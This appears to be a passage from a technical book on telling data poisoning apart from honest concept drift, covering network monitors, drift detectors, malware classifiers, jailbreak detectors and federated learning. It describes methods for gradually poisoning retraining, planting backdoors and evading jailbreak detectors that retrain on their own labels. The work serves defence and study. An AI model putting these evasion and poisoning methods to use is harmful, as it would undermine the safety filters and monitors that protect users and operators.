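Kloft and Laskov also asked whether it matters which old reading the detector discards. If it discards the oldest, or one at random, the attacker still advances in proportion to the number of readings he sends. They then tried discarding the stored reading nearest to the new one, which should keep the stored readings varied. In simulations with 100 stored readings, the attacker's progress was again proportional, and when each reading consisted of many numbers, he moved the centroid faster than under the simple rule.

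*Adversarial Anomaly Detection* later estimated the minimum number of poisoned readings for three other kinds of detector. It describes the injected readings as benign in themselves and their effect as concept drift. The attack would look that way to an operator who did not know the source of the readings.

### The price of forgetting

Keeping all the data, which the table seems to favour, also limits how fast the detector can follow an honest change. The proof of the logarithmic bound requires only that each accepted reading lies within r of the centroid, so the bound applies whoever sent the readings. A detector that started with 1,000 readings and kept everything would need at least 6,400 more to follow an honest shift of two radii. If it started with 100,000, it would need about 639,000 more, which would take six years at one reading every five minutes.

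Forgetting old readings removes this delay, but it also lets an attacker move the centroid as fast as honest change does. Suppose honest traffic moves by one radius every 10,000 readings, or about five weeks. The centroid of a forgetful detector trails behind by a distance that grows with n. If n is 10,000 or more, the centroid eventually trails by a full radius, and the detector starts to flag typical honest readings. The operator therefore has to choose a smaller n, but then an attacker who supplies all the readings can move the centroid by one radius with fewer than 10,000 of them. Any n that lets the detector follow honest change at a given speed also lets such an attacker move the centroid at least that fast.

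Discarding old readings does help once an attack is over. A monitor that retrains on one week's readings should recover soon after the attacker stops sending chaff, while a detector that keeps everything retains the poisoned readings until somebody finds and removes them.

The conflict is less severe if the attacker controls only part of the data. Suppose a fraction ν of the readings is his and the honest readings stay centred on the same point. Kloft and Laskov show that the expected displacement of a forgetful detector then approaches a limit of

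ν / (1 − ν)

radii, because honest readings keep pulling the centroid back. With 5% of the readings, the attacker can move it by about 0.05 radii on average, and with half of them by one radius. To move it by two he needs more than two-thirds. The number n does not appear in the limit, so faster forgetting gets him there sooner but takes him no further.

This is a good argument for capping the share of training data that any one source can supply, as Bursztein recommended for spam reports. A cap is harder to apply to the Abilene monitor, where each reading adds up traffic from many senders. Someone who sends only a small part of the traffic can still affect most of the week's 2,016 readings. The formula also assumes that honest traffic has no trend. When it has one, the attacker's push adds to it, and the operator sees only the sum.

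Kloft and Laskov considered false alarms as a second constraint on the attacker. Dragging the centroid a long way leaves legitimate readings outside the accepted region, so the detector begins to flag them. If the operator stops the learning whenever false alarms become too frequent, the attacker can move the centroid only up to a strict limit. But rapid genuine drift has the same effect on legitimate readings, so this rule can stop the model from learning when it most needs to adapt.

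### Speed as a sign of attack

The joint guidance in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is the source of the rule of thumb that slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. According to the guidance, this is because attackers often want to change a model's performance quickly and by a lot. On 22 May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

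The boiling frog attack is a counterexample to the rule. An operator who applied the rule to growth of 5% a week would conclude that the traffic was drifting and retrain the monitor, which is what the attacker needs. The guidance's own list of causes of drift also includes sudden changes that are not attacks. A data feed might switch from miles to kilometres, which raises every recorded distance by 61% overnight, or a merger might create new patterns of data access that an AI system could mistake for a security threat.

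The agencies say only "more likely", so a few exceptions do not refute the rule. Whether it holds on average depends on how common each kind of change is. Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator sees 200 real changes and ten attacks, and that 50 of the real changes and eight of the attacks are abrupt. Attacks then make up 14% of the abrupt changes but only 1% of the slow ones, so speed helps somewhat in telling them apart. But an abrupt change is still about six times as likely to be real as to be an attack, contrary to the second half of the rule. The proportions would also shift if attackers read the public guidance and slowed down.

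Watching for abrupt change at least forces an attacker to move slowly. In the 2009 test, the monitor at first rejected more chaff from the attacker who increased it by 15% a week than from those who increased it more slowly. A slower attack requires the attacker to keep control of his machines for longer. It also gives the operator more time, and he may learn something from outside the data, such as whether a campus really has more users. Researchers have since built attacks on neural networks that also accumulate over many updates.

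An operator can catch some slow changes by comparing this week's traffic with traffic from three months ago as well as last week's. Traffic that grows 5% a week nearly doubles in three months, though legitimate growth could produce the same increase.

An operator could check a retrained monitor more directly by adapting the way Rubinstein and colleagues measured missed detections. Before the monitor goes live, the operator could add simulated floods to a copy of recent readings, one flow at a time, and count how many the new model misses. This resembles Reject On Negative Impact, applied to a whole week of training data. In the 5% schedule, the share of floods missed would have risen from about 4% to 50% in three weeks, a far larger change than the one in the traffic.

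A high count identifies the flow that the new model fails to protect, but it does not prove an attack. Nelson found that on the Abilene data, even without poisoning, the PCA monitor consistently tended to miss floods on the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles. The operator can hold back the update and monitor the affected flow with an older checkpoint, accepting some extra false alarms, while asking the hub where the additional traffic is coming from.

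## A drift detector built to ignore injected data

The network monitor retrained every week, whether or not the traffic had changed. Many systems that learn from a stream of data retrain only when a drift detector signals a change. This saves computing time, but an attacker who can set off the detector can choose when the model retrains. In 2020 Korycki and Krawczyk proposed a detector meant to respond to real drift and ignore injected data, and a journal published the work in 2023.

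### How two common detectors work

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which Gama and colleagues published in 2004, watches the classifier's error rate. On a stable stream a classifier should make fewer mistakes as it learns, so DDM treats a clear rise in the error rate as a sign that the data have changed. It works like this:

1. The classifier predicts the label of each new example, and DDM records whether the prediction matched the label that came with it.
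2. DDM calculates the error rate p over the i examples since its last reset, and the standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
3. It remembers the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest. Call them p_min and s_min.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min, DDM gives a warning, and the system starts saving new examples.
5. If p + s reaches p_min + 3·s_min, DDM signals drift. The system replaces the classifier with one trained on the saved examples, and DDM starts counting again.

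Suppose a spam filter is at its best so far, with 50 mistakes in 1,000 messages. Then p_min is 0.05 and s_min is about 0.007, which puts the warning level at 0.064 and the drift level at 0.071. A new kind of mail arrives, and the filter gets 40% of the new messages wrong. DDM warns after about 20 of them and signals drift after about 40, when the filter has made 16 new mistakes.

An attacker can cause the same 16 mistakes by mixing 15 wrongly labelled messages with 25 genuine ones, on which the filter makes its usual one mistake. The alarm then makes the damage worse, because it triggers a replacement filter that learns only from recent messages. The 15 wrongly labelled messages are more than a third of those, but only 1.4% of the 1,040 that the old filter has processed.

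ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, compares recent results with older ones. Bifet and Gavaldà published it in 2007. It keeps a window of results, with 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer:

1. ADWIN adds each new result to the window.
2. It tries many ways of cutting the window into an older part of n₀ results and a newer part of n₁, and compares the averages of the two parts.
3. If the averages differ by more than a threshold at any cut, it signals drift and drops the oldest results. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

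In the basic version the threshold is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m )

where n = n₀ + n₁, 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, and δ sets how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. With 800 older results, 200 newer ones and δ = 0.002, the threshold is 0.21. If the filter's error rate was 5% in the older part and 30% in the newer part, the difference of 0.25 is enough for an alarm. An attacker could produce it with 53 wrongly labelled messages among the 200.

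In this use, both detectors work from a list of right and wrong answers, so they respond the same way to two streams that produce the same list. This is true even if a person reading the messages could easily tell the streams apart. A detector that used the content of the examples might do better, but it could not separate an attack from an honest change that produces identical data.

### Scattered errors and false concepts

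Korycki and Krawczyk divide attacks on such systems into two types. In an instance-based attack, the attacker scatters single corrupted examples through the stream, for instance by flipping labels or altering features. In a concept-based attack, the injected examples form a coherent pattern, so each has similar neighbours with the same label. Filters that look for isolated anomalies miss these examples, but the attacker needs to know the real data well to construct them.

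In their view, scattered poison does not cause false alarms but can seriously hinder adaptation to a real change. For example, suppose DDM monitors a filter on a two-class stream, and an attacker flips 25% of the labels from the start. If the filter's true error rate is 5%, it appears to be 27.5%. When a real change pushes the true rate to 40%, the apparent rate rises only to 45%. That rise is half as large as it would have been without the flips, and s_min is twice as large, so DDM needs about 200 new messages to signal the drift instead of 40.

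The claim about false alarms is less convincing. In the example above, if the attacker starts flipping labels after DDM has recorded a low error rate, flipping even 5% of the labels would set it off in fewer than 500 messages.

If an attacker injects a false concept while the data is stable, the system discards a good model and trains a bad one, which might benefit a competitor who uses the same stream. Injected data can also block adaptation during a real change and waste experts' labelling time. If the system selects 100 examples for an expert to label each day and 60 are fake, only 40 labels are left for the real change, however accurate the expert is.

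### A network that learns what the stream looks like

The detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reproduce its input. One layer of units holds the features of an example and a second, hidden layer holds a compressed description of it. The researchers added a third layer for the class label. For each mini-batch of 25 to 100 examples, the detector does the following:

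1. It passes each example and its label through the hidden layer and reconstructs both.
2. It calculates the reconstruction error, the square root of the summed squared differences between the original values and the reconstructed ones, and averages it over the mini-batch.
3. It fits a straight line to the averages of recent mini-batches to find the trend. The number of mini-batches in the fit adjusts itself, by a method borrowed from ADWIN.
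4. It applies a Granger causality test, a statistical check of whether one series helps to predict another, to the trends of successive mini-batches. If the earlier trend helps to predict the later one, the detector reports no drift. If it does not, the detector signals drift.
5. It trains the network on the mini-batch, so that its picture of the stream stays current.

Suppose an example has the features (1, 0) and the label (1, 0), meaning the first of two classes. If the network reconstructs them as (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2), the error is √0.13, or about 0.36. If somebody flips the label to (0, 1) and the network reconstructs the unfamiliar combination as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), the error rises to √0.90, or about 0.95.

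So far this is another drift detector, and poison can mislead it twice, by raising the error and by training the network. The researchers therefore added two protections. The first changes the training rule. Ordinarily the network adjusts the weight w between two units by

w ← w − η(E_recon − E_data)

where E_data measures how strongly the two units are active together on the real mini-batch, E_recon measures the same for the reconstructions, and η is the step size. The robust version multiplies E_data by a factor calculated from the losses in the mini-batch, with the aim of limiting the influence of extreme examples. The second protection is a gate on each input unit. The network keeps a model of what noise looks like, and when an input seems to fit that model, the gate switches the unit off so that the network does not learn from it.

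Both protections discount whatever looks unusual, and after a real change the honest examples look unusual too. One flipped label among 49 normal examples should be easy to discount. But a false concept of 250 examples, the size the researchers used, would fill between two and a half and ten mini-batches if it arrived all at once. Those mini-batches would give the network the same evidence as the start of a sudden real change. The network could delay adapting until the new pattern has lasted, but it would then react late to every real change.

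### The test on twelve streams

Six of the test streams came from artificial generators and six from real datasets, including sensor readings, particle physics and network intrusions. The streams ranged from 1 million to 9.6 million examples. The researchers poisoned each stream either by flipping the labels of a randomly chosen 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of examples, or by injecting 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 false concepts of 250 examples each. They compared the robust detector with five others: EDDM, ECDD, FHDDM, RDDM and WSTD. Two of these are derived from DDM, but the researchers tested neither DDM itself nor ADWIN. They paired all six detectors with the same type of classifier, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, and tuned each detector for each stream.

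They scored the detectors with their own measure, Relative Loss of Robustness. In their commentary they treat higher scores as better, but their formula implies the opposite. The table gives the highest score among the five rivals and the score of the robust detector.

| Stream | Label flips: best rival | Label flips: robust | False concepts: best rival | False concepts: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
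| Hyperplane (artificial) | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| LED (artificial) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| RBF, gradual drift (artificial) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| RBF, sudden drift (artificial) | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| SEA (artificial) | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| RandomTree (artificial) | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Protein structure | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Higgs particle data | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
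| Laboratory sensors | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Botnet attacks | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Network intrusions | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Supersymmetric particles | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The robust detector has the highest score on every stream, leading by 0.08 to 0.21 for label flips and by 0.16 to 0.36 for false concepts. It still leads when only 5% to 30% of the examples have labels.

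The researchers also removed the two protections in turn. These are averages over the 12 streams, combining the tests with full and partial labels:

| Version of the detector | Label flips | False concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Robust training rule only | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Gate only | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The training rule helps more against scattered errors, and the gate helps more against false concepts. The unprotected network did only slightly better than the existing detectors, so most of the advantage came from the protections.

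### A loss on which high scores win

The formula for Relative Loss of Robustness at poisoning level l is

(M₀ − M_l) / M₀

where M₀ is the performance on the clean stream and M_l the performance on the poisoned one. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the loss is 0.25, and a detector unaffected by the poison scores 0. On this definition the robust detector, with 0.85 on the Hyperplane stream, would be the worst of the six. The researchers call it the best, and they report that its accuracy never dropped sharply, even with 25% of the labels flipped.

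The formula for combining the five levels does not fit the tables either. It multiplies each loss by a weight, with weights that sum to 1, then divides the total by the number of levels. With five equally weighted levels, the result cannot exceed 0.2, yet the scores go up to 0.95.

The tables may show the share of performance each detector kept, M_l/M₀. That would agree with the commentary and explain why scores are lower under false concepts, which the researchers describe as the more harmful attack. But it implies a strange result on the two-class protein stream. ECDD scored 0.17 there under false concepts, so accuracy would have averaged at most 17%, far worse than random guessing. At the highest level, the injected examples made up about 0.26% of that stream, roughly one false concept in every 96,000 examples. The classifier would have had plenty of clean data between attacks to recover.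 Korycki and Krawczyk say that all five rivals ended up worse than random guessing under false concepts, but they do not explain why the classifier failed to recover.

The 2023 journal version has the same formulas and again presents the new detector as the best on this measure. In 2024 the journal published a two-page correction, signed by Korycki and Krawczyk, which is worth consulting before using the scores. The tables are some evidence that the robust detector coped better with these attacks than its five rivals, but they don't reliably show how much better.

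The experiment also leaves partly open whether the detectors can tell drift from poisoning. It measured how well the classifier performed with each detector, but did not separately count alarms for real drift and alarms for false concepts. A detector that rarely signalled anything might score well on a poisoned stream whose real drift was mild.

### Is poison always brief and rare?

The design depends on the researchers' expectation that attacks, unlike real drift, are brief and rare. The false concepts they injected fit this expectation, making up at most about 2.5% of any stream, but their label flips did not, because the flips continued throughout and reached 25%.

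Real attackers need not limit themselves to short bursts or small amounts of data either. Spammers reported huge amounts of spam to Gmail as harmless, and the gradual attack on the network monitor continued without pause until the flood. Legitimate changes can also be small or periodic. The supermarket's delivery messages may stay at 3% of a user's mail for years, and holiday shopping comes and goes every December. A detector that ignores short bursts and small minorities of the data would miss these changes.

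The attacks were also fixed in advance and not designed to evade the detector. The researchers flipped labels at random and took the false concepts from standard generators. An attacker could train a similar network on similar data and send only examples that this network reconstructs well, or make a false concept last until the detector accepted it. So the results show resistance only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or doesn't respond to it.

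### Attacks aimed at malware drift detectors

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, August 2026) reports tests of attackers who do take the drift detector into account. In its scenario, a security team has a neural-network malware classifier and a detector that ranks new files by how far they have drifted from the training data. An analyst examines the 500 most drifted files and blocks any malware among them, which is a form of fixed-size quarantine. To succeed, a malicious file has to fool the classifier and stay out of the top 500.

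The team used two collections. The Windows collection had about 22,300 training files and 6,212 newer ones, so the analyst's budget covered 8% of the new files. The Android collection had about 45,500 training files and 4,103 newer ones, and the budget covered 12%. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data. He trained his own substitute models on it and used them to find one set of changes he could make to any malicious file. He could only add features to a file, for example by padding it, because removing features might break the program.

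Against the classifier alone, the attacker's success rate rose from 78% at the tightest limit on the size of his changes to 100% at the loosest on the Windows files, and from 72% to 99% on the Android files. Drift detectors complicated this pattern, and the two that the team tested reacted differently.

CADE compresses each file into a short list of numbers, arranged so that files of the same class lie close together. It ranks a file as drifted if the file is far from the centre of every class. Very large changes to a file produce feature values that were not in CADE's training data, which pushes the file away from the centre of the harmless class. Beyond a certain point, larger changes therefore reduced the attacker's overall success.

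The tested version of Transcendent draws a boundary between malicious and harmless files and ranks a file as drifted if it lies unusually near the boundary for its class. A heavily altered file can land on the harmless side, far from the boundary, and pass as typical. The same file could rank near the top of CADE's list and near the bottom of Transcendent's.

The researchers also tested a backdoor attack. The attacker adds a set of changes to harmless programs and uploads them to a platform where the security team collects recent samples. The programs are still harmless, so their labels are correct. The attacker wants the classifier to associate the changes with harmless files, so that it lets through malware carrying the same changes.

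Here the drift detector helps the attacker, because the security team retrains on the most drifted files it has seen. The analyst's check of the labels does not protect against this, just as careful labelling did not protect the spam filter from the dictionary attack. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, by Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, studies backdoors planted in intrusion detectors, whose data also change as people install new applications and new malware appears.

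The attacker's changes often worked without poisoning, which limited how much poisoning could help him. When he could change at most 50 features, 4,000 poisoned Android files raised his success rate against the classifier from 72% to 88%. On Windows files, under the tightest limit on changes, 1,000 poisoned files raised it from 78% to 86% when he had planned the changes with a substitute classifier, but lowered it from 79% to 74% when he had used a small copy of CADE's network.

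More poison could make the attacker less likely to fool both the classifier and the detector. CADE's network has to reconstruct each file as well as group it with its class, and there is limited room near the centre of the harmless class. In one test with a small version of the network, malware carrying the trigger lay 1.15 units from that centre when the training data included 100 poisoned files, and 2.33 units away when it included 1,000. In a larger network the distance hardly changed, from 0.63 to 0.59. The protection is a side effect of the small network's limited space, and an attacker could avoid it by sending fewer poisoned files.

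To isolate the effect of poisoning, Yang and colleagues added only poisoned files at retraining, so their results don't show how well CADE or Transcendent would separate poisoned files from legitimate new software. They do show that training on a file because of its drift score is risky. A safer system would use the score to decide which files to hold back, and would check where a file came from before training on it.

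### Drift that attackers cause

A defender who ignored everything attackers send would also ignore new kinds of attack, which an attack detector needs to learn. For example, people keep inventing new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse.

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted on which ones worked. The researchers used the votes to estimate which were popular each day, so part of the timeline is simulated.

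The researchers trained a language model on the first month to recognise jailbreaks and then left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Attackers caused this drift, but it was not poisoning, because they only wanted to get past the chatbot's safeguards. The researchers assume that the correct label for each prompt stays the same, which makes this input drift.

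The team then retrained the detector every week on its own labels. Each week's model labelled the new prompts, and the next model learned from those labels as if they were correct. With the detector set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts by mistake, the results over the whole period were:

| Training after the first month | Jailbreaks detected |
|---|---|
| None | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.7% |
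| Weekly, with human labels | 99.7% |

The detector's own labels were as good as human ones because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough that each model still detected most of the following week's jailbreaks. However, the method depends on starting with a good detector. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, a detector that began with only one week of human-labelled data and retrained every two months on its own labels did no better than one that never retrained.

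Retraining only on unusual data also lowered the detection rate, which is another reason not to fill a training set with the data that looks most novel. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector found 97.8% of jailbreaks after retraining on the half of the prompts it was least certain about, 99.8% after retraining on all of them, and 98.0% without retraining.

The detector's own labels would probably be less reliable in ordinary use, where jailbreaks are rarer. In the dataset, one prompt in six is a jailbreak, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives about 20 wrong "jailbreak" labels and nearly 3,900 right ones. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about half of the "jailbreak" labels would be wrong, and the next model would learn from them.

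Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector or do not adapt to it. An attacker who knew about it and adapted could send harmful prompts that it only just accepts. The detector would label them harmless, the next model would learn that label, and the following week the attacker could send prompts that would have been rejected before. This would be a boiling frog attack in which the detector, rather than the attacker, mislabels the data.

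The researchers' second method, active monitoring, does not rely on the detector's labels. It judges a prompt by what it does to a chatbot:

1. A moderation tool checks the chatbot's response. If the response is harmful, the prompt becomes a suspect.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests, each of a different type, into the same surrounding text and sends the results to a small test model.
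4. If the responses include at least five types of harm, the system classifies the surrounding text as a jailbreak.

Active monitoring found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The retrained detector did better on familiar jailbreaks, but active monitoring did better on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were not in the dataset, AutoDAN and GCG. Among those that produced harmful responses, active monitoring caught 51% of the AutoDAN jailbreaks and 79% of the GCG ones, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%.

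An operator could combine the two methods to quarantine suspect prompts. If the detector labels a prompt harmless but active monitoring labels it a jailbreak, the operator can keep it out of the next training run until an analyst has read it, and then add it with the correct label. In the 2023 data, 57% of the jailbreaks that the detector missed had produced a harmful response, and active monitoring could detect three-quarters of those.

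## A shared model updated by many participants

The operators of the spam filter, the network monitor and the jailbreak detector could all look at the data before training on them. In federated learning the operator cannot. Each participant, such as a phone or a hospital, trains on its own data and never shares them. One round goes like this:

1. A central server sends the current model, called the global model, to the participants.
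2. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, a list of the changes it would make to the parameters.
3. The server combines the updates into one and applies it to the global model.

FedAvg, the usual way to combine updates, averages them, weighting each participant by its number of training examples. Google has used federated learning to predict the next word on its Gboard phone keyboard, and WeBank has used it to assess credit risk. But as Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) note in *FLTrust*, a single malicious participant can manipulate a model trained with FedAvg at will.

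Honest participants can also send unusual updates. *FedDAA* (2025) points out that participants' data may change at different times and in different directions. One hospital may see a new disease months before the others do. The server has no access to patient records and receives only an update unlike the rest.

### Distance from the other updates

Suppose five hospitals train a model together, and for one parameter they send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0. The mean is 1.4 and the median is 1.0. The 3.0 may come from an attacker or from a hospital treating a new disease, and in either case it has little effect on the median.

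Two other common rules also rely on distance. The trimmed mean drops the k largest and the k smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum compares whole updates. If the operator expects at most f malicious participants among n, Krum gives update i the score

s_i = sum of squared distances from g_i to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours

and the server adopts the single update with the lowest score. In the example, with f = 1, each score uses two neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.01 and the 3.0 scores 7.61, so the server adopts 1.0.

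If the disease spreads, more hospitals will send 3.0. The table shows what each rule gives as the fourth hospital and then the third join the fifth:

| Rule | One hospital sends 3.0 | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Trimmed mean (k = 1) | 1.03 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Krum (f = 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The median and Krum follow the change only when most hospitals have seen the disease, which may be too late for the first hospital's patients. Three attackers could also produce the last column, and an attacker who can register fake participants may easily gain a majority.

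Excluding honest participants can make a model less accurate even when nobody attacks. On one version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a model trained with Krum misclassified 10% of the test images with no attack, compared with 4% for plain averaging. Krum uses one participant's update per round and discards everyone else's, so the model learns less from unusual handwriting.

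Attackers get past these rules by sending malicious updates that resemble honest ones so closely that the server accepts them, as *FedGuard* (2025) describes. A neural network has thousands or millions of parameters, and small changes to each can add up to a large change in behaviour. An attack that researchers optimised against Krum raised the error in the MNIST test from 10% to 90%.

### Agreement with a small trusted dataset

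In FLTrust, the server compares each update with one of its own. The operator collects a small clean dataset by hand, perhaps 100 examples. Google, for instance, asked employees to type on Gboard for this purpose. In each round the server trains on this dataset, called the root dataset, and obtains an update g₀. It then gives participant i's update a trust score:

trust_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g₀))

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀, so that no participant gains influence by sending a huge one, and then averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

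In a model with two parameters, suppose the root update is (1, 0). Three ordinary hospitals also send (1, 0), and each gets a trust score of 1. A hospital with a new disease sends (0.5, 3) and scores 0.16. An attacker sends (10, 10) and scores 0.71. The attacker has 18% of the total weight, and the hospital with the new disease has 4%. If the new disease also reversed an old pattern, so that the hospital sent (−0.5, 3), its score would be 0 and the server would exclude its update. A more patient attacker could send (1, 0.3), score 0.96, and push the second parameter a little in each round.

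In the same MNIST test, FLTrust nevertheless kept the error at 4% under every attack, the same as plain averaging without an attack. This held even when 60% of the participants were malicious and had adapted their updates to FLTrust. A rule based on distance from the majority could not be expected to work when most participants are malicious.

But FLTrust works only while the root dataset resembles the participants' data overall. Its mathematical guarantee makes the stronger assumption that the root data and every participant's data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover the hospital with the new disease. The operator can refresh the root dataset, like the trusted mail in Reject On Negative Impact, but the hospital whose update is under suspicion may have the only labelled examples of the disease.

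Later methods relax parts of this scheme. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) corrects a divergent update towards a trusted direction from a root dataset. This keeps an unusual honest participant in training but weakens whatever was new in the update. *GShield* (2025) needs no clean dataset. Its server learns what honest updates look like during initial rounds that it assumes are free of attackers. What it learned would be out of date after real drift.

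### Consistency with a participant's own past

A hospital that treats unusual patients every month sends unusual updates every month, and neither Krum nor FLTrust takes this into account. *FLDetector* (2022) compares each participant with itself. If a participant's data stay the same, its update should change from one round to the next only because the global model has changed, and the server can predict by how much:

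predicted update = last update + H × (change in the global model)

H is a matrix that describes how quickly updates change as the parameters change. Calculating it exactly would take too much computation, so the server approximates it from earlier rounds with the standard L-BFGS algorithm. The server measures the distance between each participant's predicted and actual updates and averages it over recent rounds. When these averages fall into distinct groups, the server flags the participants in the group with the higher averages.

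Suppose a hospital's last update was 1.0, the global model's parameter has since fallen by 0.2, and H is 2. The server predicts that the hospital's next update will be 1.0 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. A hospital with unchanged data sends an update close to 0.6, however unusual its patients are. If the first patients with the new disease arrived this week, the hospital might send 2.6 and look like an attacker.

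The jump should not last. Once the new patients are part of the hospital's data, its updates become predictable again, and its score falls as the surprising round drops out of the average. An operator could therefore hold the hospital's updates back for some rounds before deciding whether to expel it. Unfortunately, an attacker who corrupts his data once and then follows the protocol would become predictable in the same way. If he corrupts the data before the first round, there may be no jump at all. (Both points follow from the formula. The 2022 experiments did not test drifting participants.)

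In later tests, FLDetector often failed to tell attackers from honest participants. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) traces the failures to two design choices. FLDetector uses the same matrix, H, for every participant, which fits poorly when their data differ greatly. It also averages scores over past rounds, so a participant with a long honest record can turn malicious and go unnoticed at first. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (September 2026) replaces the shared matrix with a separate estimate for each participant. That should help a hospital whose patients have always been unusual, but the prediction will still be wrong for one whose patients have just changed.

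*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found FLDetector inaccurate in many cases. It proposes identifying attackers after an attack is discovered, by tracing an input that the model misclassified back to the participants responsible. This method identified attackers almost perfectly in tests. A simpler variant that used only the misclassified input misidentified more than 10% of honest participants (at least eight) as attackers on one image collection, because it could not distinguish one group of honest participants from the attackers.

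### Honest participants whose data change

These results come mostly from participants with fixed data. Peng, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift*, observe that federated-learning studies commonly train on static datasets, although real data often arrive as a stream that shifts over time. It is therefore hard to say how often any of the three approaches would flag a drifting hospital as an attacker. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) criticizes existing detectors for often flagging honest participants as malicious, and the rate is probably higher for honest participants whose data are drifting.

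The term "client drift" makes the published tests easy to misread. Xiao and colleagues report good results against both client drift and attacks, but they use the term to mean that participants' data differ from one another, as when one hospital has always treated more children than the others. A hospital whose patients changed in March poses a different problem, because neither its own past nor the root dataset is a reliable guide to its next update.

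*Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) considers change over time, using the example of medical scanners that wear out. It classes the resulting updates as unintentional poisoning and proposes to catch them with the same anomaly test as deliberate attacks. That is sensible for a worn scanner, whose images would make the model worse, but the test would also flag the hospital with the new disease, whose data should be used to train it.

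*Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, 2022) uses the history of each participant's updates to detect malicious participants and, as a separate category, honest but unreliable ones. The method works with up to 47.5% malicious and 10% unreliable participants. An operator could use the distinction to expel an attacker but ask an unreliable hospital to check its equipment.

*FedDAA* suggests a gentler response to unusual updates. It groups participants into clusters by the rule that links inputs to labels in their data, and lets the number of clusters change over time. A hospital with the new disease could train in its own cluster until others joined it. The method is meant for drift, but the separate cluster would also quarantine an attacker placed there, preventing damage to the model that the other hospitals use. However, a single hospital may have too little data to train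 a good model.

Laboratory results confirming the new disease would be a good reason to admit a held update, as would similar updates from a second hospital whose identity the operator has verified. Updates from phones are harder to check because the operator can't ask a million Gboard users why their typing has changed.

### Recovering the global model

Detection usually takes many rounds, and by then the attackers have changed the global model. Rollback doesn't help if the server can't tell which checkpoint is clean, and retraining from scratch would require every remaining participant to repeat its share of the training.

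Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, replace most of that work with estimates. During the original training, the server saves the global model and every participant's update in every round. After it has identified the attackers, it removes them, returns to the initial model and trains again. For most rounds it estimates what each remaining participant would have sent:

estimated update = stored update + H × (recovered model − original model)

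This resembles the prediction in FLDetector, but it compares the same round in two training runs, and each participant has its own H. The recovery goes as follows:

1. For the first 20 rounds, the participants calculate their real updates. The server uses these to work out the first H for each of them.
2. From then on, the server uses estimates, except that every tenth round is an exact one, in which everybody sends a real update and the server refreshes H.
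3. If an estimate contains an abnormally large value, the server asks that participant for the real update.
4. The last five rounds are exact.

Suppose a hospital's stored update is 0.8, from a round in which the original model's parameter was 2.0. In the same round, the recovered model's parameter is 1.7. In the latest exact round, the recovered model's parameter was 0.2 below the original's and the hospital's update was 0.1 below the stored one, so H is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. The estimated update is therefore 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

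On MNIST, with 100 participants and 2,000 rounds, this schedule includes 222 exact rounds. Participants therefore avoid about 89% of the work, close to the 88% that the researchers measured. In one test, 40 attackers had planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and retraining from scratch both reduced its success rate to 1%, and both resulting models misclassified 7% of ordinary images.

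The researchers also removed parts of the method in turn. These are the error rates after an attack intended to ruin the model's general accuracy:

| Method of recovery | Test error on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Stored updates, reused unchanged | close to random guessing |
| Exact rounds only, no estimates | 61% |
| FedRecover without the exact round every ten | 37% |
| FedRecover without the check for large values | 26% |
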